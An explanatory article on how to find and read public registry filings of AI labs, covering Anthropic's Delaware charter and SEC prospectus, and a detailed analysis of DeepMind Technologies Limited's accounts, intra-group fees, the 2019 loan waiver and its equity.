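# Corporate Registry Filings of AI Labs: DeepMind's Accounts, Anthropic's Charter and What They Reveal

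## What company registries hold on AI labs and how to get it

A company registry is a public office that records which companies exist, who runs them and, in some countries, how much money they make or lose. The firms that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, appear in these registries. Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that Google bought in 2014, has a British company that files yearly accounts. Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models, has a charter on file in Delaware and, since October 2026, a prospectus on file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, have records in several places.

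People who study AI governance are interested in these documents because the companies have little choice about filing them. Unlike a lab's blog post about its mission, a balance sheet has contents set by law, and in Britain directors who fail to deliver one commit a criminal offense. The documents are also partial and easy to misread, because their drafters were writing for creditors, tax offices and investors, not for readers worried about AI.

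If a limited company fails, its shareholders lose only what they put in, so anyone who lends to it or trades with it has reason to check its finances. This is why British law requires limited companies to file accounts. According to guidance from Companies House, the United Kingdom's public register of companies, the duty covers every limited company, but an unlimited company, whose owners are liable for its debts, is exempt unless it belongs to certain kinds of group. In the United States, a state such as Delaware creates the company and requires little beyond its founding document, and federal law requires accounts only once the company raises money from the public.

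### Entities, shares and boards

"Lab" is an everyday term, and one lab may include a dozen legal entities, each of which can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. Each set of accounts covers only the entity, or group of entities, named on its cover.

DeepMind shows how much a lab can differ from its registered company, which in this case is the British company DeepMind Technologies Limited (company number 07386350). According to the company's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, other companies in the group of Alphabet, Google's parent, employ its workforce, and its turnover (the British term for revenue) consists of payments from those companies for research and development. Its board had two members, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, and did not include Demis Hassabis, who leads the lab. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind's teams with Google Brain,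 its other main AI research group, but the directors reported that this had no impact on the company's operations. The company is in effect a contractor inside Alphabet, and its accounts are not the budget of Google DeepMind.

Companies divide their ownership into shares, which Americans also call stock, and may create several classes with different rights. Founders and employees typically hold common stock. Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights, most importantly the right to be paid before common stockholders in a sale or liquidation. Voting rights can also differ between classes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two classes of common stock, Class A and Class N, whose rights are identical except in voting and conversion. A Class A share has one vote, while a Class N share ordinarily has none. Class N is held mainly by strategic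 business partners. A company can therefore own a large part of Anthropic without being able to vote in its elections, so readers of a news report about a "stake" need to know the class of share to judge how much control it gives.

Stockholders elect a company's board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, so the right to elect directors matters more than almost any other right attached to a share. In most companies, people with a larger financial stake have more votes in that election. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board, which is one reason outsiders looked for Anthropic's charter.

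A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs. As the software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out, US nonprofits must file public documents every year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency; PBCs do not have to.

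### Companies House

Of the registers that matter here, Britain's Companies House provides the most information. It requires yearly accounts even from dormant companies. Small companies may leave things out, but a large one must file in full: a profit and loss account, a balance sheet signed by a director, explanatory notes, a directors' report, a strategic report on the business and its risks, and an outside auditor's report. The notes are usually the most useful part, because loans between sister companies and promises of support from a parent tend to appear there.

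Anyone can read all this without paying or registering. Readers can search the "Find and update company information" service by company name or number, open the filing history and download the documents. Companies House provides free images of documents from 2003 onwards, which covers the whole life of every AI lab. Its "follow" service emails a link as soon as the registrar accepts a new filing. Programmers can get the same data through a free API.

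The filing history gives the date, form code and a one-line description of each filing, and a few codes cover most of what a reader needs. AA marks a set of accounts and AAMD an amended set. SH01 records an issue of new shares. AP01 records the appointment of a director and TM01 a director's departure. PSC02 and PSC07 record the start and end of someone's status as a "person with significant control", which in most cases means an owner of more than a quarter of the shares or votes. CS01 is a yearly confirmation that the company's details are up to date. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*, for example, includes an SH01 for shares issued on October 24, 2019, and a pair of PSC forms showing that Deepmind Holdings Limited replaced Alphabet as the registered controller on November 4 of that year. It also shows that DeepMind filed its 2021 accounts on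 September 27, 2022 and an amended version on October 13, so a reader who stopped at the first document would have used superseded figures.

A private company has nine months from the end of its financial year to deliver its accounts, and a public company has six. DeepMind's year ends on December 31, so its accounts for 2025 were due by September 30, 2026. It is worth checking for a few weeks after the deadline, because five of the seven sets of DeepMind accounts for 2016 to 2022 have a filing date after September 30. Most of those dates are only days after it, but the 2019 accounts are dated December 16, 2020, in the first year of the pandemic. Because of the delay, money that DeepMind spent in January 2025 may not have shown up in public until twenty months later.

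Fines for late filing run from £150 for a private company that is up to a month late to £1,500 after six months, which would be too small to matter to a company of this size. The stronger deterrent is that every director risks prosecution and a potentially unlimited fine.

In guidance last updated in November 2023, Companies House described its checks on accounts as basic. It checked that the documents were the right ones, covered the right year and were properly authenticated, and it warned readers not to take publication as a sign that it had verified anything. Parliament has since given the registrar more power to query and reject filings, but for a company like DeepMind the main check is still the audit. Ernst & Young audited the 2024 accounts and, in its opinion, they gave a true and fair view of the company's affairs.

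### Delaware and its order form

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever their offices are. The state's Division of Corporations keeps each company's certificate of incorporation, or charter, which creates the company, sets out its classes of shares and their rights, and, for a public benefit corporation (PBC), names the public benefit. A company must file an amendment to change any of this. A new round of investment normally brings a new class of preferred stock, so the amendments give a rough history of the company's fundraising.

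Companies incorporated in Delaware pay a yearly franchise tax and file a short report with it, but they do not file a profit and loss account, a balance sheet, or the private contracts that stockholders sign with the company and with one another. For a lab with an unusual structure, these contracts may matter as much as the charter.

The state also does not publish charters online for free. To order one, a buyer fills in the Delaware Division of Corporations' one-page *Certification Sheet* with the company's name and its file number, which is listed in the state's online entity search. The buyer chooses a plain or certified copy, and orders all charter documents, a "restated forward" set (the latest complete rewrite of the charter and anything filed after it) or a specific document by date. The full set is more useful to a researcher, who can compare versions to find changes that nobody announced.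 The Division recommends its online request service but also accepts orders by post with a cover memo.

The Delaware Code's *Amounts payable to Secretary of State upon filing certificate or other paper* sets the price of a plain copy at $10 for the first page and $2 for each page after that. A certified copy, which a court or a bank might want, costs $50 plus $2 a page. A 26-page charter therefore costs $60 plain or $102 certified. For faster service, Delaware's *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* of August 2024 lists $1,000 for one hour and $500 for two hours. The same statute exempts the state from having to provide its records in bulk or as searchable data, so no one can search the charters of every AI company in Delaware at once, and each charter has to be bought separately.

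### The Securities and Exchange Commission

The SEC's files are the most detailed, but a company files little with the SEC until it sells securities to the public. It then has to publish a prospectus, filed on Form S-1, with several years of financial statements, a long account of the risks, and exhibits that include the charter and important contracts. After listing, it files annual reports on Form 10-K, quarterly reports on Form 10-Q, and shorter notices of major events on Form 8-K. All of these filings are free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database.

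A company can keep early drafts of its S-1 private. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, and the public version followed on October 26. For almost five months, the SEC's staff could read the document but outsiders could not. The public version still lacked the price and number of shares on offer, which Anthropic (2026) said in its filing announcement had not yet been set. To find out what investors paid, a reader needs the final prospectus, which a company files after setting the price. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026.

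Neither the SEC nor Companies House vouches for the filings it publishes. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries a notice that no regulator has approved the shares or judged whether the prospectus is accurate. The pressure to be accurate comes from investors, who can sue over a misleading prospectus.

### Where each lab files

DeepMind's accounts are at Companies House, under DeepMind Technologies Limited. Its ultimate parent, Alphabet, is a listed company and reports to the SEC, but Alphabet's reports include DeepMind's costs only in much larger totals.

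Anthropic's main entity is Anthropic, PBC, a Delaware corporation. Its charter is filed in Delaware and its prospectus with the SEC. Anthropic also has a British company. Companies House's *Company Overview for ANTHROPIC LIMITED (14604577)* lists an incorporation date of January 19, 2023 and a December year end, so the company's accounts follow the same timetable as DeepMind's.

OpenAI's filings are more scattered. The nonprofit at the top files yearly with the IRS, while the business beneath it is a PBC with a charter in Delaware. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, a June Associated Press article, that the company had filed confidentially for a listing, had set no date, and had not yet disclosed how much money it was making. OpenAI's British company does file accounts, and the London business newspaper City AM drew on them in its article *Anthropic*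 to report current assets of £56.2 million at the end of 2024. O'Brien put the value of OpenAI as a whole at $852 billion. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap between them suggests that a local subsidiary's accounts are a poor guide to the whole lab.

xAI first incorporated in Nevada, where the secretary of state keeps company charters. It is owned by SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned in June. By then SpaceX had begun the investor meetings that precede a listing, and its prospectus is the place to look for xAI's finances.

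### How outsiders obtained Anthropic's charter

Before October 2026, none of Anthropic's governance documents were on a free public website like the SEC's, and the company had described its Trust only in outline. For instance, it had said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but not how large those supermajorities had to be.

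In mid-2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked the safety practices of AI companies, ordered the charter and its earlier versions from Delaware. AI Lab Watch published *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* the day after the documents arrived. The charter supplied the missing voting thresholds. It did not settle how much power the Trust had, because much of that depended on the Trust Agreement, the contract that governs the Trust, and Delaware had no copy. Stein-Perlman also cautioned that a reader without legal training could easily miss a loophole, and asked for someone with expertise in corporate law to review the text.

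Another outsider later paid $60 for a plain 26-page copy of the March 2025 version, then waited a few months before scanning it and putting it online in late 2025. That charter became freely available more than half a year after it was filed, but Delaware caused hardly any of the delay. The obstacle was that someone had to think of ordering it. Anthropic's earliest charter dates from 2021, so when Stein-Perlman wrote about one in 2024, anyone with a few dozen dollars could have been reading them for three years.

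In February 2026, Willison asked Claude for Anthropic's past mission statements, and it found the shared folder where Stein-Perlman had stored the charters. Anthropic's current terms are now in the exhibits to its prospectus, so there is no need to buy them. Delaware is still the source for older versions that nobody has scanned and for the charters of labs that have not gone public.

| Question | Document to read | Where to get it | Main limit |
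|---|---|---|---|
| Does DeepMind make a loss? | Profit and loss account in the yearly accounts (form AA) | Companies House, free | Covers one entity, whose only customers are other Alphabet companies |
| Does Anthropic make a loss? | Financial statements in the prospectus, then Forms 10-K and 10-Q | SEC, free | No public version before October 26, 2026 |
| Does a parent subsidize the lab? | Notes to the accounts on intra-group loans and support; share issues (form SH01) | Companies House, free | The group itself sets the prices its companies charge one another |
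| Who controls the lab? | Charter, for the votes of each share class | Delaware, $10 plus $2 for each further page | Omits the names of stockholders and their private agreements |
| | Governance sections and exhibits of the prospectus | SEC, free | Exists only for companies that sell shares publicly |
| | Persons with significant control (forms PSC02 and PSC07) | Companies House, free | May name a holding company and not the ultimate owner |
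| What is the lab worth? | Charter, for the authorized number of preferred shares and their original issue price | Delaware, same fees | Gives the most shares a company may issue, not the number it has issued |
| | Final prospectus, for the offer price and the share count | SEC, free | Fixes the value on one day |

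## Reading DeepMind's turnover, costs and losses

A profit and loss account starts with a company's income for the year, subtracts its costs, and ends with the profit or loss after tax. DeepMind Technologies Limited's account fits on one page. Most of its large items come from dealings with other Alphabet companies, so the final profit or loss depends heavily on what DeepMind and those companies agree to charge one another.

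### The account line by line

The accounts for 2024, which the directors approved in July 2025, report turnover of £1,325.4 million, down from £1,526.9 million the year before. DeepMind did not break this down by customer or type of work. British regulations allow directors to omit that breakdown, and because Alphabet owns the whole company, accounting rules also excuse DeepMind from listing its transactions with sister companies. The accounts show that Alphabet companies paid for research, but not which ones paid or what they received.

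Administrative expenses, listed below turnover, were £1,114.3 million and cover nearly everything the company spends, including research. The largest part, according to a note to the accounts, is £1,011.9 million of "staff costs and other related costs". All of this reached DeepMind as recharges, which are bills from sister companies for costs they paid first, such as the researchers' salaries.

This line covers more than payroll because it includes "other related costs". eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* put the 2018 total at £400 million, including pensions and travel, up from £200 million in 2017 and £105 million in 2016. The total roughly doubled each year, though the line alone does not show how much of the increase came from hiring and how much from higher pay.

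Subtracting staff costs from administrative expenses leaves £102.4 million for everything else in 2024, compared with £564.5 million in 2023. The directors attribute the fall in expenses to lower recharges from other Alphabet companies. Recharges for staff rose by £186 million, so the reduction must have come from other costs, which the accounts do not identify. Academic donations and sponsorships, one of the few items the directors name, fell from £14.4 million to £3.9 million, which explains very little of the reduction. Google may have spent less on the unidentified costs, or another Alphabet company may have started paying them.

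Technology companies often pay staff partly in stock, and accountants record the value of that stock as a cost. DeepMind's accounts have no separate line for it, but in the 2022 accounts the directors gave lower stock-based compensation as part of the reason staff costs had fallen by 39%, from £969.4 million to £594.5 million. Staff costs are therefore an unreliable measure of the lab's size, because the cost of stock awards can drop sharply while the same people stay in their jobs.

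In 2024 DeepMind also had £6.1 million of other operating income and earned £13.6 million in interest, mostly on loans to sister companies. This brought its profit before tax to £230.8 million. Tax of £57.0 million, close to the standard British rate of 25%, left a profit for the year of £173.9 million.

The tax line is an accounting charge and may differ considerably from the tax a company pays that year. Deferred tax made up £29.2 million of the 2024 charge, or about half, mostly because the company was using up losses from earlier years. A company can set old losses against new profits to reduce its tax bill, and it records the expected saving as an asset, which shrinks as it uses the losses. DeepMind's asset for past losses fell from £42.4 million to £13.1 million during 2024, so at that pace it would have run out in 2025. The balance sheet also shows £90.0 million of corporation tax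 due back to the company.

Headcount is missing from the 2022, 2023 and 2024 accounts because the company has no workforce of its own. CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a page on a site that republishes company data, lists "0 employees", which matches the accounts but is useless as a description of the lab. Press reports on the 2019 and 2020 accounts put headcount at about 1,000. Readers can't calculate the average cost per employee from DeepMind's recent accounts, but they can for OpenAI's British company. Ingham (2026) reported in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* that the company had an average of 110 staff and staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards.

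The table gives amounts in millions of pounds. The figures for 2021 to 2024 come from the filed accounts, and earlier figures come from press reports about the accounts. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Year | Turnover | Administrative expenses | Staff and related costs | Headcount | Profit or loss after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 102.8 | – | 398 | – | Loss of about 470 |
| 2019 | 265.5 | 717 | 468 | About 1,000 | Loss of 476.6 |
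| 2020 | 826.2 | 780 | 467 or 473 | About 1,000 | Profit of 43.8 |
| 2021 | 1,364.7 | 1,253.5 | 969.4 | – | Profit of 102.4 |
| 2022 | 1,080.7 | 1,009.6 | 594.5 | Not given | Profit of 60.9 |
| 2023 | 1,526.9 | 1,390.6 | 826.2 | Not given | Profit of 112.9 |
| 2024 | 1,325.4 | 1,114.3 | 1,011.9 | Not given | Profit of 173.9 |

The 2018 loss is calculated from Bloomberg's *Google's DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020), which reports that the 2019 loss of £476.6 million was 1.4% larger than the previous year's. Anyone updating the table can look for the 2025 accounts in the filing history.

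Press reports conflict on DeepMind's staff costs, leaving two possible values for 2020. TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google's business* (2021) gave £467 million for 2020, while ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* gave £473 million for 2019. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m*, written when the 2019 accounts came out, gave £468 million for 2019. British accounts print the current and previous year in adjacent columns, and both later articles probably took their figure from the wrong column. If so, the 2020 figure is £473 million. The difference is small here, but the same mistake with turnover would have produced an error of more than half a billion pounds.

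### How Alphabet companies set the fee

DeepMind's fee follows cost-plus pricing, in which the seller charges the buyer the cost of a job plus an agreed percentage. In its 2022 accounts, DeepMind described the fee as including a margin based on the expenses it incurs in doing the work. Its wording in the 2023 and 2024 accounts is vaguer, mentioning only a margin in the calculation. DeepMind doesn't give the percentage in any of the three years.

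Suppose a lab spends £100 million a year on research and has one customer, a sister company that pays a flat £40 million. The lab reports a loss of £60 million, and the parent lends it the money to cover the gap. The next year, the sister company agrees to pay all of the lab's costs plus 6%. The lab again spends £100 million on the same people and projects, but it now reports a turnover of £106 million and a profit of £6 million, even though nobody outside the group has bought anything. The parent's consolidated accounts, which combine the accounts of all its companies and cancel out payments between them, show the lab's research costing £100 million in both years.

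The fee is costs × (1 + margin), so the profit is costs × margin. A lab on these terms does not make a loss on its contract work as long as the fee covers all its costs. The more it spends, the more profit it reports, which would be very unusual for an ordinary business.

Tax is one reason for the margin. If a British company did research for an American parent and charged only what it cost, Britain would have no profit to tax. Transfer pricing rules therefore require related companies to charge each other roughly what unrelated ones would. This limits Alphabet's choice of price, though it usually leaves an acceptable range. In its report on the 2023 accounts, DeepMind's auditor, Ernst & Young, named the recharging of payroll and administrative costs as an area where managers might override controls. It said it had reviewed the transfer pricing policy and tested the calculations. An auditor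 can establish that the company applied its policy correctly, but the resulting profit still does not measure what the research was worth.

A reader can estimate the margin as the percentage by which turnover exceeds administrative expenses. It was 8.9% in 2021, 7.0% in 2022, 9.8% in 2023 and 18.9% in 2024. A single fixed percentage is hard to square with the 2024 figure. Costs fell by £276 million that year, so at the 2023 margin the company would have made about £109 million on its contracts, but it made £211 million.

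The percentage may have gone up, it may apply to only some costs, or part of the profit may not have come from the fee. In the 2024 accounts, the directors list a government credit for research spending among their main estimates, but they don't give its size or say which line they recorded it in. If they deducted the credit from expenses, the estimated margins are too high.

### From a loss to a profit in 2020

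Between 2019 and 2020, DeepMind's turnover more than tripled, from £265.5 million to £826.2 million, while costs rose only 9%, from £717 million to £780 million. The company made its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020, after losing £476.6 million in 2019.

DeepMind's change from a loss in 2019 to a profit in 2020 came entirely from what other Alphabet companies paid it. Turnover covered 37% of administrative expenses in 2019 and 106% in 2020. If DeepMind had charged for its 2019 work at the 2020 rate, it would have had a turnover of about £759 million that year and an operating profit of about £42 million. Charging for its 2020 work at the 2019 rate would have led to an operating loss of about £491 million, larger than its operating loss in 2019.

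The filed explanation, as quoted by TechTalks, was that DeepMind earned its revenue through a service agreement with another group company for research and development. This gives no reason for the increase. A source told CNBC that the rise could be "creative accounting", a suggestion ITPro also reported. According to TechTalks, the idea was that Alphabet could set any price it liked for DeepMind's services and so make the company appear profitable. DeepMind did not comment.

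TechTalks also guessed that Alphabet was giving some of its applied AI work to DeepMind, whose technology it had used to cut power consumption in data centers and to develop self-driving cars. That may well have happened, but enough extra work to justify another £561 million in fees would normally need many more people, and staff costs hardly changed. It seems more likely that Google began to pay the full cost of research that DeepMind was already doing. The accounts don't show whether it did so for tax reasons, because it had started to use more of the research, or because it wanted to stop financing the company through loans, of which it had waived £1.1 billion in 2019.

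The accounts show little sign of the concealment that "creative accounting" suggests, since anyone who read them could see that the customer belonged to the same group. But the critics were right that the 2020 profit is not evidence that DeepMind had found a market for its research or become less dependent on Google, which it relied on for loans before 2020 and for fees afterwards.

DeepMind's profits did not quickly make up for its earlier losses. Its profits for the five years from 2020 to 2024 add up to £494 million, only slightly more than it lost in 2019. At the end of 2024 it still had an accumulated deficit of £558.8 million. The deficit would have been smaller without the £175 million dividend it paid its parent company in 2023, when it made a profit of £112.9 million. Dividends do not appear in the profit and loss account because they are a distribution to owners, not a cost.

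### Different figures for the same loss

The press reported DeepMind's 2019 loss as £460.9 million, £476.6 million or $649 million. City A.M.'s *Google AI unit reports huge losses* used the first figure, which is the loss before tax. Bloomberg used the second, the loss after tax, which others rounded to £477 million. The third is the after-tax loss in dollars. Subtracting expenses from turnover gives a fourth figure, an operating loss of about £451 million before interest and tax.

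All of these figures are correct, but mixing them leads to mistakes. Tax added £15.7 million to the loss in 2019, though many readers would expect a loss-making company to have no tax charge. Someone who compared the after-tax loss of £470 million for 2018 with the pre-tax loss of £460.9 million for 2019 could report that DeepMind's losses had shrunk, when the after-tax loss had grown. It is safest to use the last line of the account for every year and to keep the amounts in pounds, since a change in the exchange rate can look like a change in the business.

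### How much of Google DeepMind the company covers

A more serious error is to treat DeepMind Technologies Limited as the whole of Google DeepMind. At the end of 2024 the company's computer equipment had a book value of zero, and its furniture and fixtures were worth £176,000. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating during the year, an average of about 0.84 megawatts. That fits the leased offices mentioned in the notes on energy use, but training frontier models takes far more power. The chips and data centers behind Google's models must therefore belong to other Alphabet companies. Some of their cost may reach DeepMind through recharges, but the accounts don't show how much. They also don't separate spending on safety research from spending on other research.

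The directors' statement of their duties also describes a company with little independence. Management reports on research collaborations and compliance to Alphabet's board, which shares the information with DeepMind's directors. Companies House lists DeepMind's direct parent, Deepmind Holdings Limited, as having the right to appoint and remove those directors.

The merger with Google Brain in 2023 widened the gap between the lab and the company. DeepMind's directors called it an "internal alignment of priorities" and saw no effect on the company's operations. The accounts give little reason to credit the merger with that year's 41% rise in turnover. In explaining the rise in expenses, the directors cited a £232 million increase in staff costs but did not mention Google Brain, and the accounts do not show whether the recharges include former Google Brain staff. Turnover fell by £202 million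 the following year, which would be hard to explain if the company had come to represent the whole merged lab.

The legal arrangement stayed the same at the time of the merger, but the directors rewrote their description of the company. In the 2022 accounts its mission was to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity", and in the 2023 accounts it was to build AI responsibly and improve billions of people's lives. The directors also replaced a reference to machine learning research with one to "AI systems development" and added the risk that other Alphabet companies might fail to attract and keep talented staff.

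DeepMind's profit also doesn't show that Google's lab is in better financial health than its rivals, because DeepMind Technologies Limited has a contract that covers its costs. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to outside customers and can misjudge what those customers will pay. The British accounts don't include Alphabet's costs and revenues for its AI products, which a reader would need to tell whether Google earns back what it spends on AI.

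Google reorganized DeepMind's leadership in August 2026, and Demis Hassabis stepped down as the lab's chief executive. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) is a message about the changes, which Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, had shared with the lab's teams. *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO* (Nolan, 2026) connected the exit with low morale, departing staff and delayed models. According to *DeepMind往事* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the lab would no longer have a separate chief executive and would become fully part of Google's organization.

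DeepMind Technologies Limited has to keep filing accounts for as long as it remains on the register, whoever runs the lab. Hassabis was not one of its directors in 2023 or 2024, so unless he had joined the board since then, his departure would not have required a form TM01. Google could still decide to move the research contracts to another company or close this one. The first signs would be new entries in the filing history, such as a change of controller or an application to strike the company off. Searching for these by company number is better than searching by name, because names change. According to CompTrack, the company was called Friars 2022 Limited for its first two months in 2010.

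A shift of work to another Alphabet company would be harder to spot, because it might show up only as lower turnover and recharges. The 2026 accounts, due by September 30, 2027, will be the first to cover the months after the reorganization. The 2025 accounts may mention it sooner, since directors must report important events between the year's end and the day they approve the accounts. They reported none in 2022, 2023 or 2024.

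## Tracing Alphabet's loans to DeepMind and their waiver

DeepMind lost more than £470 million in each of 2018 and 2019 and still paid its staff and suppliers. The source of that money appears on the balance sheet, not in the profit and loss account. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on the last day of the year. The difference between the two is the company's equity, the part that belongs to shareholders, which is negative if the company owes more than it owns.

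### How a parent funds a subsidiary

A parent company can keep a loss-making subsidiary going by lending it money, buying new shares in it, making a capital contribution (money or other value for which it gets no shares in return), or paying it for services. Each appears on a different line of the accounts.

| Method | Where it appears in DeepMind's filings | Effect on equity | Effect on profit |
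|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | "Amounts owed to other group undertakings", in the note on creditors | None | Any interest reduces it |
| New shares | "Called up share capital", and form SH01 | Increases it | None |
| Capital contribution | "Capital contribution", in the equity part of the balance sheet | Increases it | None |
| Service fee | Turnover | Increases it if the fee exceeds the costs | Increases it |

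"Group undertakings" are the other companies under Alphabet. Of the four methods, Alphabet has the least freedom with fees, because transfer pricing rules limit them. Alphabet says in its UK tax strategy that it seeks to comply with these rules.

### The debt in the 2018 accounts

Until 2019 Alphabet relied heavily on loans to fund DeepMind. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reported from the 2018 accounts that DeepMind had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet. BNN Bloomberg gave the same two figures. PYMNTS's headline, *DeepMind AI Firm Owes £1.04bn To Owner Alphabet*, attributed the whole debt to the parent, overstating Alphabet's share by about £157 million, or 18%.

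Anyone can check a headline like this in a few minutes. The balance sheet line "Creditors: amounts falling due within one year" gives the company's total short-term debts, and the note it refers to splits that total by type of creditor. In the 2024 accounts, for example, the total is £131.3 million, made up of £118.0 million owed to other Alphabet companies, £8.2 million owed to suppliers and £5.1 million in accruals, which are costs the company has run up but not yet paid. A journalist who reported the whole £131 million as debt to Alphabet would be repeating the PYMNTS mistake.

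Under DeepMind's accounting policies, a debt counts as short-term, or "due within a year", unless the company has an unconditional right to put off repayment for at least twelve months. A loan that the parent could call in at any time therefore counts as short-term even if nobody expects it to do so. City AM was right that the £1.04 billion was due in 2019, but this did not mean that Alphabet wanted its £883 million back that year. BNN Bloomberg noted that DeepMind also had written assurances of financial support for at least another year.

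### What the waiver changed

Thomson (2020) reported in *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* that Google waived repayment of a £1.1 billion loan to DeepMind in 2019. The lender was Google Ireland Holdings Unlimited, according to DeepMind's annual report, quoted in gogolos' *DeepMind’s mounting losses*. The waiver covered the loans and their accumulated interest. Since DeepMind owed £883 million at the end of 2018, Alphabet companies must have lent at least another £200 million or so, counting interest, before the waiver.

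When a lender waives a loan, the borrower's liabilities fall and its assets stay the same, so its equity rises by the amount waived. DeepMind's 2022 accounts list a capital contribution of £1,114.8 million that was already on the balance sheet on January 1, 2021. This figure matches the waived sum and has not changed in any later year.

The waiver did not reduce the 2019 loss. Expenses exceeded turnover by about £451 million, which accounts for most of the reported pre-tax loss of £460.9 million. If DeepMind had counted the waiver as income, it would have reported a profit of more than £600 million. When an owner forgives a debt in its capacity as owner, accountants treat the relief as funding, not earnings. If an unrelated bank had forgiven the same loan, DeepMind would normally have recorded a gain.

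The waiver had little effect on later profits. The remaining £9 million or so of DeepMind's 2019 pre-tax loss was probably mostly interest, and by 2021 its interest bill was £4,000.

Besides the widely reported waiver, DeepMind's equity changed in other large ways in 2019. CompTrack lists an issue of 5.25 billion new shares on October 24 at 10 pence each, a total of £525 million. Four days later, according to Companies House, the company filed a resolution, a solvency statement, a statement by its directors and a new statement of capital. A British private company files these documents when it cancels share capital without going to court, and its directors must declare that it can pay its debts. The cancelled amount normally moves into the profit and loss reserve (the running total of past profits and losses), where it offsets old losses. By the end of 2024, DeepMind had a single share with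 a face value of a hundredth of a penny.

These figures are enough to estimate DeepMind's equity before and after the reorganization. Amounts in the table are in millions of pounds. The last row comes from the 2022 accounts, and the other balances are worked backward from it using the reported profits and losses, the share issue and the waiver.

| | Share capital | Capital contribution | Accumulated profit or loss | Total equity |
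|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 (estimate) | 0 | 0 | −926 | −926 |
| New shares, October 24 | +525 | | | +525 |
| Cancellation of shares, October 28 | −525 | | +525 | 0 |
| Waiver of loans and interest | | +1,115 | | +1,115 |
| Loss for 2019 | | | −477 | −477 |
| End of 2019 (estimate) | 0 | 1,115 | −878 | 237 |
| Profit for 2020 | | | +44 | +44 |
| January 1, 2021 (filed) | 0 | 1,115 | −834 | 281 |

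The index of filings does not give the amount cancelled, but the arithmetic supports £525 million. If the cancellation is left out, DeepMind's accumulated losses at the end of 2018 are £401 million, which can't be right because the company had never made a profit and lost £470 million in 2018 alone. Including it raises the total to £926 million. Losses for 2017 and 2018 account for £772 million of that, leaving a plausible £154 million for all earlier years.

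The 2020 accounts, filed on October 4, 2021, are the best place to confirm each step. Their statement of changes in equity also includes the previous year, so one document covers the waiver, the shares and the first profit. The 2022 accounts go back only to the start of 2021, so they show the capital contribution only as an opening balance, with no explanation.

The table doesn't show what Alphabet paid for the new shares. It may have put in £525 million of cash, or it may have cancelled more debt in exchange for them. Form SH01 has a space for the company to describe any non-cash payment, so the answer should be in the document for October 24, 2019.

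### How Alphabet has funded DeepMind since

Service fees have covered DeepMind's costs since 2020, and DeepMind now lends other Alphabet companies more than it borrows from them. At the end of 2024 they owed it £459.1 million and it owed them £118.0 million, a net £341 million in DeepMind's favour, up from £210 million a year earlier. DeepMind earned £11.1 million in interest on intra-group loans in 2024.

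DeepMind takes part in cash pooling, an arrangement in which the companies of a group place their spare cash with one of them. Its balance sheet has no line for cash, and some of what looks like lending is DeepMind's own bank balance, held by another Alphabet company. Claims on sister companies made up about two-thirds of DeepMind's assets at the end of 2024, but this does not make it one of Alphabet's financiers in any meaningful sense.

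That may be why the directors still rely on a promise from Google. In the accounts for 2022, 2023 and 2024, they report written assurances from Google LLC, the main Google company in the United States, that it will provide "adequate financial support" for at least twelve months after they approve the accounts. The promise appears in the notes under "basis of preparation", where directors explain why they expect the company to stay in business. Such letters are common in large groups. They don't specify an amount and must be renewed every year.

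The waiver also made it easier for DeepMind to pay money to its parent. British law lets a company pay dividends only out of its accumulated realized profits minus its accumulated realized losses. DeepMind began 2023 with accumulated losses of £670.6 million on its profit and loss reserve, yet paid its £175 million dividend that year. The directors presumably counted the capital contribution as available for dividends, since the reserve alone would not have allowed one. If so, the 2019 waiver allowed DeepMind to pay a dividend equal to about 16% of the debt Alphabet gave up.

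### Generosity, bookkeeping or dependence

Google subsidized DeepMind when it lent the money and DeepMind spent it, mostly before 2019. The waiver itself brought in no new cash, though many reports treated it as a gift. CFO, a publication for finance executives, wrote that Google was continuing to "heavily subsidize" DeepMind by writing off its debt, and quoted Business Insider, which saw evidence of Google's commitment to its investment. Adding the £1.1 billion to the 2019 loss to get Google's "support" for that year counts much of the same money twice. DeepMind's losses up to the end of 2019, about £1.4 billion on the estimate above, are a better measure, but even they leave out the fees that Alphabet companies had already paid.

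For Alphabet's shareholders, the waiver was close to a transfer between two parts of the same company. The loan and its waiver both cancel out in Alphabet's consolidated accounts, as the service fees do.

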